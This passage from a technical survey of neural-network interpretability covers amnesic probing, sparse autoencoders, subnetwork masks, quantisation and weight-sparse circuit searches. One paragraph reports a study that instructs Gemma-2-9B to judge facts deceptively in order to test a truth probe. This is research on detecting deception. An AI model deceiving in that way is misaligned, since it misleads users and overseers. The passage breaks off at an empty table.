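The result applies to that layer and to inputs that included the word BERT had to predict. Even with those inputs, deleting the property shifted BERT's predicted probabilities by an average of 0.01 on the Kullback–Leibler measure, where 0 means no change. When the experimenters hid the word, the same deletion lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly more than random deletion did. Deleting the property from the middle layers had a larger effect, so BERT may use phrase boundaries earlier and no longer need them at the end.

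INLP can remove much more than its target. The 738 directions in the first row are nearly all of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing random directions did almost as much damage. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the tests and found that random removal did more damage than INLP in two of them. They also tried two methods that remove fewer directions. Mean projection removes one per label, the difference between the average activations for that label and for all the others. LEACE removes a similar number and provably erases all linear information about the property.

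When LEACE was used to delete dependency information, word accuracy fell from 94.1% to 86.8%, compared with 93.7% after random deletion. For the 45 tags, accuracy was 71.0% after LEACE and 94.0% after random deletion. Elazar and colleagues were therefore right that BERT uses these properties, but their method greatly overstated how much. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not repeat the phrase-boundary test because the data were unavailable. Removing too much information would tend to make a property look more important than it is, so it can't easily explain why accuracy did not fall in the original test.

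All three methods remove only what a linear probe can find, so later layers may recover the property from information encoded non-linearly. Elazar and colleagues saw probe accuracy rise again in some later layers.

### Sparse autoencoder features as probes

A probe needs labels, so it can find only the properties that someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to find properties without labels. It turns a layer's activations x into a longer list z, in which most entries are zero, and then reconstructs x from that list:

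z = f(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·z + b_dec

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained to reconstruct a network's activations from a vector z that has few active entries. Each entry, or feature, is a weighted sum of the activations followed by a non-linear function such as ReLU, so it works like a linear probe whose meaning people have to guess afterwards. The zeros are in z, and their positions change with the input, so an SAE does not set any of the network's weights to zero.

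*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes sparse probing, a common test that trains a classifier on only k of the features in a sparse autoencoder (SAE). High accuracy with a small k means that a concept lines up with a few features. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites evaluations in which SAE features did not consistently outperform simple linear methods on probing tasks.

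Good scores on such tests may be weak evidence that the features are real. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the fourth recovered 43%.

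Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on real language models while fixing some of the SAEs' parts at random values or keeping them close to their random starting values. These constrained SAEs scored 0.69 on sparse probing, against 0.72 for fully trained ones, and were about as good at editing the model's answers (0.73 against 0.72). One version let each direction move up to 37 degrees from its random starting point, so it did learn something. Even so, a high score is weak evidence that an SAE has found the directions the network uses.

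Features that dominate a probe may also have little influence on the output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, to judge factual statements deceptively, and examined a truth probe on it. They ranked 16,384 SAE features by how strongly each one moves the probe's score, and separately by gradient, which measures how much a small change in each feature would move the gap between the model's scores for "True" and "False". The top 100 features in each ranking had 12 in common, compared with fewer than one expected by chance.

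Removing 16 features that ranked high for both the probe and the model's output changed the model's answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 changed it on 27%. Removing equally large sets that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6% of answers, and removing random sets changed 1%. Part of this gap is expected, because the features that ranked high for both had already shown an influence on the output. The 6% is more informative, since these features strongly affect the probe but seldom change the answer. When the experimenters ranked features on half of the 1,600 statements and tested on the other half, the figures were closer, at 12.2% for features that ranked high for both and 8.5% for those that ranked high only for the probe. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 4.8 points for 800 statements, which is too wide to distinguish the two, though sharper tests for proportions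 might.

Probes can also fail to locate where a property matters. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a probe with perfect accuracy at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a model that processes images and text. Interventions had their largest effect at layer 5, which could not be identified from the probe's accuracy.

### Learning a mask instead of a classifier

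Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, turned probing towards the weights. Their method, subnetwork probing, searches for a part of BERT that can do the task, instead of adding a new classifier with its own hidden layer. It works as follows:

1. The program freezes BERT's weights and attaches a gate to each weight, neuron or matrix. These are the random hard concrete gates of Louizos and colleagues.
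2. It adds a small output layer that converts BERT's last activations into labels.
3. It trains the gates and the output layer together, minimising the labelling error plus λ times the average probability that a gate is non-zero.
4. λ stays at zero for the first quarter of training, rises steadily over the next half and then stays constant, so the search for a good mask starts before the pressure to remove weights.

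Cao and colleagues compared this method with an added classifier that had one hidden layer and the same kind of output layer. They also ran both probes on two altered versions of BERT, one with random layers and one with both random layers and random word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words at the input). Dependency parsing identifies which word each word attaches to and how. Scores are percentages.

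| Task | Probe | Trained BERT | Random layers | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Mask | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Part of speech | Added classifier | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
| Dependency parsing | Mask | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Dependency parsing | Added classifier | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| Named entities | Mask | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| Named entities | Added classifier | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |

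The mask scored higher than the classifier on the trained model in all three tasks. Cao and colleagues also claim that the mask learns less from random models, but the table clearly supports this only for named entities in the fully random model. On part of speech, the mask scored higher than the classifier on both random models. Still, the gap between trained BERT and BERT with random layers was larger for the mask on every task.

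A probe's complexity can be measured by the number of bits needed to transmit it. A gate that is either open or closed takes one bit, so a mask with one gate for each of BERT's 72 weight matrices takes 72 bits. This mask still did well on part-of-speech tagging and dependency parsing. The accuracy of the added classifier fell sharply at around 20,000 bits, even when each weight was generously counted as one bit. These counts leave out the output layer, which both methods train, so the full masking probe takes more than 72 bits.

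A mask has fewer free choices than an added classifier, and it can use the whole network's non-linear computation. It also indicates where the useful weights are. In trained BERT, the mask kept weights in the earliest layers for part of speech, in later layers for dependency parsing and in still later layers for named entities. In the random model, the surviving weights were spread evenly across the layers.

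However, deleting weights creates a different network, which may perform a task that the original does not. In the four-unit network, a search for a mask that makes the network double its input would succeed by deleting h4, although the full network returns x for every input x from 0 to 1. Even one gate per matrix gives BERT 2⁷², or about 5 × 10²¹, possible masks. The mask scored 87.5% on a BERT with random layers, so the embeddings, the mask and the new output layer can achieve that much without trained layers in between. Cao and colleagues cite Mallya and colleagues, who taught an image classifier new tasks by masking its weights.

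The mask therefore identifies a set of parameters sufficient for the new task, on the data tested and with the new output layer attached, but not the parameters that produce the network's own output. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) still uses the method, rounding every gate to 0 or 1 at the end. Circuit searches such as Gao and colleagues' instead apply masks to a task the model already performs.

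### Looking for the same features after quantisation

People often study a model at full precision and then run a quantised copy. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) tested whether sparse autoencoder (SAE) features survive quantisation in two small open models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Duan ran the original and quantised versions of each model on the same text and passed both sets of activations through one SAE, trained on the original and then frozen. Keeping the SAE fixed matters because, as Duan notes, SAEs trained on the same data from different seeds learn substantially different features.

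For each feature, Duan calculated the Pearson correlation between its activations in the original (x) and in the rounded model (y), over all tokens t:

c = Σ(xₜ − x̄)(yₜ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xₜ − x̄)² · Σ(yₜ − ȳ)²)

A feature "survived" if c was above 0.9, was "degraded" between 0.5 and 0.9, and was "damaged" below 0.5. Suppose a feature's activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 2 and 4. If rounding halves them all, c is still 1, because correlation ignores scale. If rounding instead changes them to 0, 2, 2 and 3, the feature becomes active on a token where it was inactive, and c falls to 0.76. The study counted only features active on more than one token in a thousand.

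| Bits per weight | Pythia: survived / degraded / damaged | Gemma: survived / degraded / damaged |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% / 1.7% / 0% | 99.1% / 0.9% / 0% |
| 7 | 86.3% / 13.7% / 0% | 81.3% / 18.7% / 0% |
| 6 | 62.4% / 36.6% / 1.0% | 51.3% / 48.7% / 0% |
| 5 | 38.0% / 49.5% / 12.6% | 27.7% / 66.4% / 5.9% |
| 4 | 14.5% / 47.8% / 37.7% | 12.4% / 32.9% / 54.7% |

At 6 bits (INT6), almost half of Gemma's features had degraded but none counted as damaged. Perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts text, would not have revealed this degradation. At 7 bits, Gemma's perplexity improved by 5.6% while 18.7% of its features degraded. Zeroing the smallest weights until perplexity was similar to that under 6-bit rounding affected mostly the same features, so zeroing and rounding seem to put similar features at risk. Features with high peak activations were the most likely to survive.

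The percentages depend on the cut-offs. In Pythia at 6 bits, 80.1% of features survive with a cut-off of 0.8, but only 44.4% with a cut-off of 0.95. Duan did not test whether the changes alter the features' effect on the output. The rounded model may also carry a degraded feature's information in a slightly different direction, which a newly trained probe could still read.

Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, found much less change when they counted dead neurons. In models with ReLU units, they called a neuron dead if its activation was zero across the whole dataset. Other activation functions rarely give exact zeros, so for models using those they counted neurons whose activations always stayed between −0.1 and 0.1. In the first layer of OPT-6.7B, a ReLU model, 23.4% of neurons were dead at 4, 8 and 16 bits. In Phi-2, the share was about 21.5%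 at all three precisions.

These results are compatible with Duan's, because a neuron can change its pattern of activity without becoming silent. Different neurons may also be dead in each version even when the counts are equal. A neuron counted as dead may still be used, because an activation of 0.1 can matter if a large weight multiplies it, and a silent neuron may respond to other inputs, as h3 does. Singh and Sajjad also counted the neurons that contribute most to predictions. Between the 16-bit and 4-bit versions, this number fell from 1,487 to 1,113 in Mistral-7B but rose from 966 to 1,104 in Phi-2.

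In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) probed Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions with the logit lens, which applies the model's own output matrix to each layer's activations and so needs no training. At 4 bits, the correct answer still appeared in the middle and late layers, though more weakly than at 16 bits, even when the model's final answer was wrong. Copying activations from the 16-bit model into the 4-bit model's early layers, at the last word of the question's subject, often restored the correct answer. Zeroing activations showed that both versions relied on the same positions.

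At 2 bits, the logit lens showed almost no trace of the answer in any layer, and copying in the correct activations at the subject did not help. Zhou and colleagues used GPTQ, which chooses rounded weights to limit the error in each layer's output, whereas Duan rounded every weight to the nearest permitted value. That difference may partly explain why the mechanism in Llama largely survived at 4 bits while most of Gemma's features did not.

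## Task circuits in weight-sparse transformers

Cao and colleagues' masks could make BERT perform tasks it does not normally perform, because their search could delete anything that interfered. Gao and colleagues run a similar search in transformers whose weights are mostly zero, using tasks the model already performs. They hope the part of the network that performs each task will then be small enough for a person to read weight by weight.

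### Twenty choices in Python code

The training data consist of 35 billion tokens of Python code, which two OpenAI language models generated. Of these, 10 billion are deliberately simple and repetitive. Most of the sparse models have eight layers and 2,048 residual channels. Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. Five of them are:

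| Task | Choice | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| single_double_quote | Close a string with ' or " | The mark that opened the string |
| bracket_counting | Close a list with ] or ]] | How deeply the lists are nested |
| set_or_string | Follow a variable with .add or += | Whether the variable began as a set or a string |
| for_while | Continue a loop with "in" or a colon | Whether it is a "for" or a "while" loop |
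| with_open | Open a file to read or to write | The file's name |

The search for a task's circuit has three steps:

1. The program freezes the model and tunes a mask over its nodes, such as hidden units and attention channels, balancing the task loss against a small charge for each node kept. It fixes the other nodes at their average values over the training data, and applies the same mask to every token of every prompt.
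2. It then looks for the number of nodes that just reaches a target loss, which is 0.15 unless stated otherwise. A model that always gave the right continuation a probability of 86% would have this loss.
3. It fits a scale and a shift to the model's final scores, because pruned models are often too confident or not confident enough. Gao and colleagues are unsure whether this step is justified in general.

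The results depend heavily on settings such as the size of the penalty, so the program runs the search 256 times for each combination of model and task.

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense model of similar pretraining loss, so both predict ordinary code about equally well. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. They mainly measured circuit size by the geometric mean of the number of edges across tasks, which keeps one very large circuit from dominating the result.

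Counting edges favours sparse models to some extent by construction. A dense model has 100 edges between ten channels and ten hidden units, whereas a model with one in ten weights non-zero has about 10. Counting nodes would not introduce this bias.

The experimenters also ran the opposite test, ablating a circuit's nodes and leaving the rest of the model intact. The model then performed much worse on the task. Ablating larger circuits hurt performance slightly more.

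Making a model of fixed size sparser gave smaller circuits but a worse pretraining loss. Making it wider while keeping the number of non-zero weights (L0) the same improved both. One reason may be that a wider model has more possible positions for each non-zero weight, so the same number of weights can express more. Training for longer lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits larger.

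### The string-closing circuit

Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that seemed simple and worked through them by hand, which took about one researcher-day each. The simplest closes strings in two stages, using 12 nodes and 9 edges.

In the first MLP layer, one hidden unit is positive whenever the token contains a single or double opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first unit's signal as its key and the second unit's as its value (the number the head copies). The query at the final token is a positive constant, so the head attends to quotation marks regardless of the rest of the text.

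For illustration, suppose the query is 1, and the key is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at the other 19 tokens. The opening mark then gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 19), or about 89%, of the attention. If the value is +1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 elsewhere, the head outputs +0.89 for a double mark and −0.89 for a single one. The sign of the output determines which closing mark gets the higher score, so the matching one does.

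OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), an article for a general audience, describes these connections as sufficient and necessary for the task.

Gao and colleagues also checked part of the description on ordinary code. Replacing the query with a constant throughout the training data raised the loss by 0.000026 nats per token (nats are the units of cross-entropy with natural logarithms). Removing the head's output raised it by 0.000147. Treating the query as constant is therefore a good approximation, but it loses about 18% of the head's contribution. Some of the circuit's nodes also keep their meaning outside the task. One is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. Gao and colleagues picked it as a favourable example, and they say that other nodes have several meanings.

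### Counting brackets, and two predicted failures

The second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. Each opening bracket writes to three residual channels, and one value channel in layer 2 sums these to form a bracket detector. The head containing this channel has near-zero queries and constant keys, so it attends to every token equally and averages the detector over the text. It writes this average to residual channel 1249, where a larger value indicates a more deeply nested list.

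A head in layer 4 turns this average into a yes-or-no answer. It has an attention sink, a learned constant in the denominator of the attention formula that lets the head attend to almost nothing. The depth signal acts as the query. The sink takes nearly all the attention when the signal is weak, but when the signal is strong enough, the head raises the score of the double bracket.

An average depends on the length of the text and on every bracket in it, including those unrelated to the list. Suppose each opening bracket contributes 1 and the second head switches on when the average is above 0.07.

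| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Circuit's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | ] | ] |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | ]] | ]] |
| Flat list after a stray bracket | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | ]] | ] |
| Longer nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | ] | ]] |

The last two rows describe mistakes one would expect from the circuit, and Gao and colleagues found both. A code comment containing an unmatched bracket made the model close a flat list with two brackets. In long nested lists, the unpruned model wrongly chose a single bracket, and the size of the effect varied with the activation of channel 1249.

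This is better evidence than a low task loss, because the circuit search never used these inputs and the second failure occurred in the network that the circuit is meant to explain. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which may be because they use a similar average, but the failure could have another cause.

The description is simpler than the circuit the search found. Gao and colleagues removed the attention layer in layer 3, which seems to amplify the signal in channel 1249, and increased the layer-2 signal to compensate. To check that the layer did nothing else, they replaced layer 3's contribution with a linear function of layer 2's. This raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.0007 nats per token, compared with 0.004 for deleting the contribution, so the replacement captured most of it. They warn that this kind of rescaling can hide cases where one node does several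 jobs.

### Edges outside the circuit

A reader who did not know the task would have to find the circuit by following edges from node to node. Gao and colleagues therefore counted every edge attached to the main components of each circuit, whether or not the task needs it.

| Circuit | Main components | Edges attached to them | Edges per component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing strings | 4 | 41 | 10 |
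| Tracking whether a variable is a set or a string | 7 | 100 | 14 |
| Counting brackets | 6 | 283 | 47 |

The string circuit uses 9 of its 41 edges. The other 32 are real connections that may matter in other text. With ten edges per component, a patient reader could check them all, and Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could understand this circuit without data from the task. They think this may be difficult for the variable circuit and would probably be difficult for the bracket circuit. The bracket circuit has 283 edges, not counting the 1,217 edges of another 59 channels and hidden units that they left out of the description.

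The variable circuit uses two attention heads. The first copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines it as a set or a string. When the variable appears again, the second head finds that copied name and copies the type to the new position. The researchers call their account of this circuit partial.

In all three cases, the reader needs the task data to know which edges to ignore. A circuit of 9 edges therefore describes one behaviour on one kind of prompt, and someone with only the file would have more connected edges to sort through, even in these hand-picked examples. More complex tasks are harder still. Gao and colleagues report that their circuits often spread a concept over several nodes that also have other functions, though less than dense models do.

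### A replication on children's stories

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained two-layer models on the SimpleStories dataset for 2 billion tokens each and repeated the search on three tasks.

| Residual channels | Share of weights non-zero | Non-zero parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | All (dense) | 1.4 million |
| 1,024 | 1 in 64 | 0.5 million |
| 3,072 | 1 in 200 | 1.3 million |
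| 4,096 | 1 in 500 | 0.9 million |

In the first task, the model continues a phrase such as "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she". In the second, the phrase has two names, as in "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", and the correct word is "him" because the first name is male. In the third, the model chooses between a full stop and a question mark.

All three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on both pronoun tasks, but on the punctuation task only two did, and by a smaller margin. Drori measured size in nodes, so the advantage of sparse models does not come only from counting edges. The circuits also looked readable. For example, one node in the two-name circuit was positive when the first name was female, and lowered the score of "him".

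Drori then compared the circuits with the models they came from. In the circuit for the first pronoun task, one attention head attends equally to every token. It still works because its value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words, so the average mostly reflects the name. In the full model, the same head attends strongly to the name, a step the circuit leaves out even though it gives the right answers.

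Some nodes also responded differently in the pruned and full models. One node in the first layer was negative on female names in the pruned model but positive on male names in the full model. A node in the punctuation circuit separated questions from other sentences after pruning, but its activation at the end of a sentence did not separate them in the full model. Labelling these nodes from their behaviour inside the circuit would therefore misdescribe the full model.

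The two-name task gave the clearest test, because Drori ran the search only on prompts in which the two names had opposite genders. On those prompts, "match the first name" and "choose the opposite of the second name" give the same answer, but they give different answers when the names have the same gender. The full model was right on 89% of opposite-gender prompts and 81% of same-gender ones, so it must mostly follow the first name.

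Drori ran the search 100 times with different random starting masks and data orders. In 77 runs, the circuit reached a loss below 0.15, the target Gao and colleagues use. Many of those 77 circuits almost never gave the right answer on same-gender prompts, which means they followed the second name. They would have passed the usual sufficiency test while computing a rule the full model does not follow.

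### Why a search can succeed on nonsense

Drori also invented a nonsense task in which the target word was "is" after a phrase with a male name and "when" after one with a female name. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the target word a probability of roughly 95%. The ordinary pronoun task needs about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

Choosing which nodes to keep is itself a way of storing information. Take a model with 10,000 nodes, a round number for illustration. The number of ways to keep exactly 30 of them is about 3.6 × 10⁸⁷, which corresponds to

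log₂ C(10,000, 30) ≈ 291 bits

Assigning one of two words to each of ten names takes only 10 bits. For a rough estimate with a harder task, suppose that every mask had an independent, even chance of being right on each of 100 prompts. One mask in 2¹⁰⁰ would get them all right, so about 2¹⁹¹ of the roughly 2²⁹¹ masks would succeed. Real masks do not behave like independent coin tosses, and many of them break the model completely. But the search has to find only one mask that works, and it uses gradients to look for it.

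One reply to Drori's post describes how this can happen in a trained network. Many nodes matter but cancel one another out, so the search can shift the output in the desired direction by removing some of them. The same can happen on a small scale in the four-unit network, where deleting h4 makes the network double its input.

Drori points to earlier work in which similar masks gave good results on vision tasks even though the model's weights were random. Papers led by Hattie Zhou and by Vivek Ramanujan established this for image classifiers. Because those networks had not been trained, the ability must have come from the mask. Cao and colleagues similarly found that a mask on a BERT with random layers did well at labelling parts of speech.

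In another reply, someone asked whether this was just the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large untrained network contains small subnetworks that learn well on their own. That hypothesis still involves training the subnetwork's weights. The mask results are more troubling for circuit research because the weights stay fixed, and choosing which parts to keep is enough to perform the task.

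The nonsense task is a control, like Hewitt and Liang's random labels for probes. A 10-node circuit for pronouns is little evidence about the model on its own, but the nonsense task needs three times as many nodes, which is some evidence that the search found something the model learned in training. By the same count, keeping 10 of 10,000 nodes allows about 111 bits of choice, so the nonsense circuit needed about 180 bits more. Gao and colleagues do not report a comparable control for their 20 tasks.

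Width may also affect the comparison between sparse and dense models. Drori's widest sparse model has 32 times as many residual channels as the dense one. If the number of nodes grows in proportion, the search has about 5 more bits of choice for each node it keeps. This wider choice could explain some of the sparse models' advantage, and no experiment here separates its effect from that of the zero weights.

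### Layer normalisation

Transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer so that its size stays roughly constant. Gao and colleagues use RMSNorm, which divides every activation by the square root of the average squared activation. Drori found that pruning shrinks the residual stream, so the final normalisation enlarges what remains.

Suppose a residual stream has only two channels. The first pushes the output towards the right answer and receives 0.3 from each of ten nodes, while the second carries everything else. The circuit keeps one of the ten nodes and nothing in the second channel.

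| | First channel | Second channel | Divided by | First channel afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3 | 4 | 3.54 | 0.85 |
| Circuit | 0.3 | 0 | 0.21 | 1.41 |
| Circuit with the full model's divisor | 0.3 | 0 | 3.54 | 0.08 |

With a tenth of the original signal, the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does. The search can therefore identify one node as sufficient when the full model used ten.

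To prevent this, Drori recorded the divisors from the full model and used them in the pruned one. The circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss. On the two-name task, the change made circuits from the 3,072-channel model follow the first name more often and those from the 1,024-channel model follow it less often. Drori tuned the search settings only once for each model and task, so chance in the settings may partly explain either result. Freezing the divisors removes one way a circuit can look better than it is, but does not make the circuit faithful.

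### Zero or mean ablation in practice

Gao and colleagues fixed the removed nodes at their averages, but Drori set them to zero (zero ablation), having found that this usually gave much smaller circuits. A reply to Drori's post reports the opposite, and in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits*, zero ablation also required more components. Which substitute gives smaller circuits seems to depend on the model and the method.

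In hindsight, Drori suspects that mean ablation would have been more faithful. It would also have required about 100 nodes to match a pronoun to a name. Mean ablation probably also weakens the normalisation effect, because nodes fixed at their averages still add to the size of the residual stream.

Gao and colleagues had argued that mean ablation was unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. Replacing activations with fixed averages may put the model into states it never normally enters, they reasoned, but this should hurt performance far more often than it helps. That seems right for a randomly chosen mask. But a search that tries to lower the loss favours the exceptions, and Drori's nonsense circuit shows that it can find them, at least under zero ablation.

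The choice also affects what the experiment measures. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* retested three published circuits and found that their scores depended heavily on such details. Two of them were much less faithful than originally reported. In a task where the model has to name the right person, an average over the task's own prompts already contains the information that the next word is a name, so the circuit does not have to compute this, as it would if the removed nodes were set to zero. The term "mean ablation" is therefore incomplete without a dataset, as the discussion of that post points out. Gao and colleagues average over all their training data, so the removed nodes pass on less information about the particular task.

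Researchers can reach different conclusions about which part of a network is responsible, depending on the ablation method they use. *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this* reports that the two methods gave different answers about which attention head produces a certain sparse autoencoder feature, though the test covered only one feature claim in one layer of one model.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) replaces a removed part with the constant that gives the lowest loss, and obtains smaller circuits with lower loss than earlier methods. This avoids mistaking damage caused by an arbitrary substitute for the effect of removing the part. But it also gives the search more freedom, and given Drori's results, a smaller circuit with lower loss is not necessarily a better explanation.

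### The pruning step and the sparse training

Drori concludes that the search algorithm is flawed and that the experiments provide little evidence about weight-sparse training itself. A later search does not change the zeros in the file, which still limit which weights the network can use. The failures predicted from the bracket circuit are also unaffected, because they occur in the full model.

The sixteenfold difference in circuit size is less certain because it comes entirely from the search. The claim that a circuit's parts do the same job in the full model is also less certain, and the removal test supports it only partly. If removing a node damages the task, the full model needs that node, but it may use it for a different purpose than the circuit does. Gao and colleagues tested their descriptions of the three hand-studied circuits by changing individual activations, but the comparison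 across all 20 tasks relies on the automatic search.

Drori did not examine the circuits released with the original work. The evidence against the search method comes from much smaller models, which were trained on stories and pruned by setting the removed parts to zero. It shows that the method can produce unfaithful circuits, but not how often it did so in the original work.

Two later papers study weight-sparse models but don't settle that question. Sheng and Fu rely on Gao and colleagues for the claim that sparse weights give smaller circuits, and they choose 75% sparsity for their graphs partly to keep them readable. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim skip the search and explain weights one at a time. They find that many more weights have explanations in sparse models than in dense ones.

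Setting weights to zero does not guarantee small circuits. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) removed weights from vision transformers after training, and the circuits became larger. They contained 7.3% of the attention heads and hidden units in the dense model, and between 0.45 and 1.52 percentage points more in the pruned models. At most 90% of the pruned models' weights were zero, far fewer than in the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues, and the pruned models were not trained under a limit on nonzero weights from the start. If Gao and colleagues' original result is right, training under that limit probably caused it, rather than the number of zeros.

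Researchers have proposed several repairs to the search:

- Causal scrubbing, a stricter test, requires that two activations with the same supposed meaning be interchangeable, and that irrelevant nodes can take any value they had in training. Gao and colleagues say that their circuits do not fully pass it. Some nodes carry information in the size of their activation, so swapping two "on" values changes the answer. Drori thinks the test may be too strict.
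- A reply to Drori suggests letting an adversary choose which of the discarded nodes to remove, so that a circuit cannot rely on one convenient combination of deletions.
- Gao and colleagues would prefer to prune edges instead of nodes. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) did this in two transformers that a program called Tracr had built from known code, and recovered the true circuits exactly. Few other tests have a known right answer, but networks built from code may lack the many cancelling parts that mislead a search in a trained model.

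Drori also ranked nodes by how much the task suffered when each was removed, then checked how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. Every circuit scored poorly. However, the missing nodes were active on most text and had no obvious meaning, so they may only keep the activations within their usual range. Developing a good measure of faithfulness would require deciding whether such nodes belong in an explanation. Drori's recommended next step, once such a measure exists, is to repeat the comparison of sparse and dense models using a search that finds circuits faithful by that measure.

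### Bridges to dense models

Weight-sparse models have to be trained from scratch, and they cost far too much to replace the dense models that people use. Gao and colleagues therefore also tried to make a sparse model that explains an existing dense one. They keep the dense model fixed and train the sparse model together with bridges that connect the two, one before every attention layer and every MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder, which turns the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which does the reverse.

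Besides predicting code, training aims to make the bridges translate activations accurately and to make a hybrid of the two models give the same predictions as the dense model alone. In a hybrid, one model processes the text up to some layer, a bridge converts the activations, and the other model finishes. A pair of four-layer models has eight places where the layers can come from either model, which gives 256 combinations. Gao and colleagues train only on the combinations that switch models once.

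They tested the bridges by changing one node in the sparse model and carrying the change over to the dense one. For the string task, they picked a channel that distinguishes single from double quotation marks. They multiplied the difference in its activation between the two cases by that channel's row in the bridge to get a change to the dense model's activations. They added this change while the dense model read a double-quoted string. As they increased its strength, the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply.

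A second test used a task in which the model should add a colon after "while True" but end the line after "return True". Changing a channel that marks lines beginning with words such as "if" or "while" made the dense model more likely to add a colon after "return True", but the effect was weaker.

In both tests, the experimenters hand-picked a node that looked important and meaningful. The results show that the bridge can be used to find a direction in the dense model's activations that affects the output as expected, but not that the dense model reaches its answer through the same steps as the sparse circuit, or which of its weights are involved. As Gao and colleagues note, a bridge resembles a sparse autoencoder whose features are the sparse model's channels, so it shares the difficulty of getting from activations to parameters.

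Some indirect evidence suggests that sparse and dense models work alike. They predict largely the same tokens poorly, and the correlation is about as strong as between two dense models with different seeds. This is weak evidence about their circuits, however, because models can make similar errors for different reasons.

Gao and colleagues call their work on bridges preliminary. They suggest training bridged models on a narrow but important kind of text, such as text in which a model deceives or refuses, because explaining a frontier model on all its training data would be too expensive. In a summary of the work, the lead author is more hopeful about a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3.

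## Whether a behaviour has only one circuit

A search can return just one circuit for a task even when others exist. This problem is separate from that of equivalent parameters in different networks, because here the network, the behaviour and the test that a circuit must pass are all fixed. The explanation of the behaviour is identifiable if exactly one circuit passes the test and only one interpretation of what its parts compute fits that circuit.

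*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats this as a problem in statistics. An explanation e has to answer questions about the network, such as what the output would be if an experimenter fixed a certain activation at zero. Its score is its average error:

L(e) = average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, the answer that e gives)

D measures how far apart the two answers are. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only permitted candidate with the lowest L. If we ask only what the four-unit network outputs for x between 0 and 1, six masks have L = 0.

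### Counting every explanation of a small network

The main example in Méloux and colleagues' enumeration is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. They tested two strategies that researchers use on larger models.

One strategy first finds a circuit that is sufficient for every test input, then interprets it by labelling each neuron with a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", that fits the neuron's activations. In this network, 85 circuits were sufficient, and each could be labelled in an average of 535.8 ways, giving about 45,500 explanations in total.

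The other strategy starts from a logical formula for XOR and looks for neurons that hold its intermediate results. To check a proposed location, the program records those neurons' activations on one input and inserts them while the network processes another. The location passes if the network's output matches the formula's prediction for every pair of inputs. Méloux and colleagues tried two formulas on this network. Both fitted, and there were 159 ways to place them, not counting placements that a broader one covers.

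A second XOR network of the same size had 59 passing circuits with 114,230 readings in total. Four of 56 candidate formulas fitted, in 12 placements. Several readings can fit the same neurons. For example, one of the network's circuits has two neurons, P and Q, in its second hidden layer, and its output can be read as "not P" or as "Q and not P".

| Inputs | P | Q | not P | Q and not P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
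| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two readings would differ in output only if P and Q were both 0, which no input produces, but Q plays a part in the answer under only one of them. Labels also depend on the cut-off the reader uses to separate 0 from 1. One neuron in the first hidden layer of the same circuit counts as "not both inputs" with a cut-off of −0.003 and as "neither input" with a cut-off of 0.321.

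Méloux and colleagues then varied the networks and their training.

| Change | Circuit first | Formula first |
|---|---|---|
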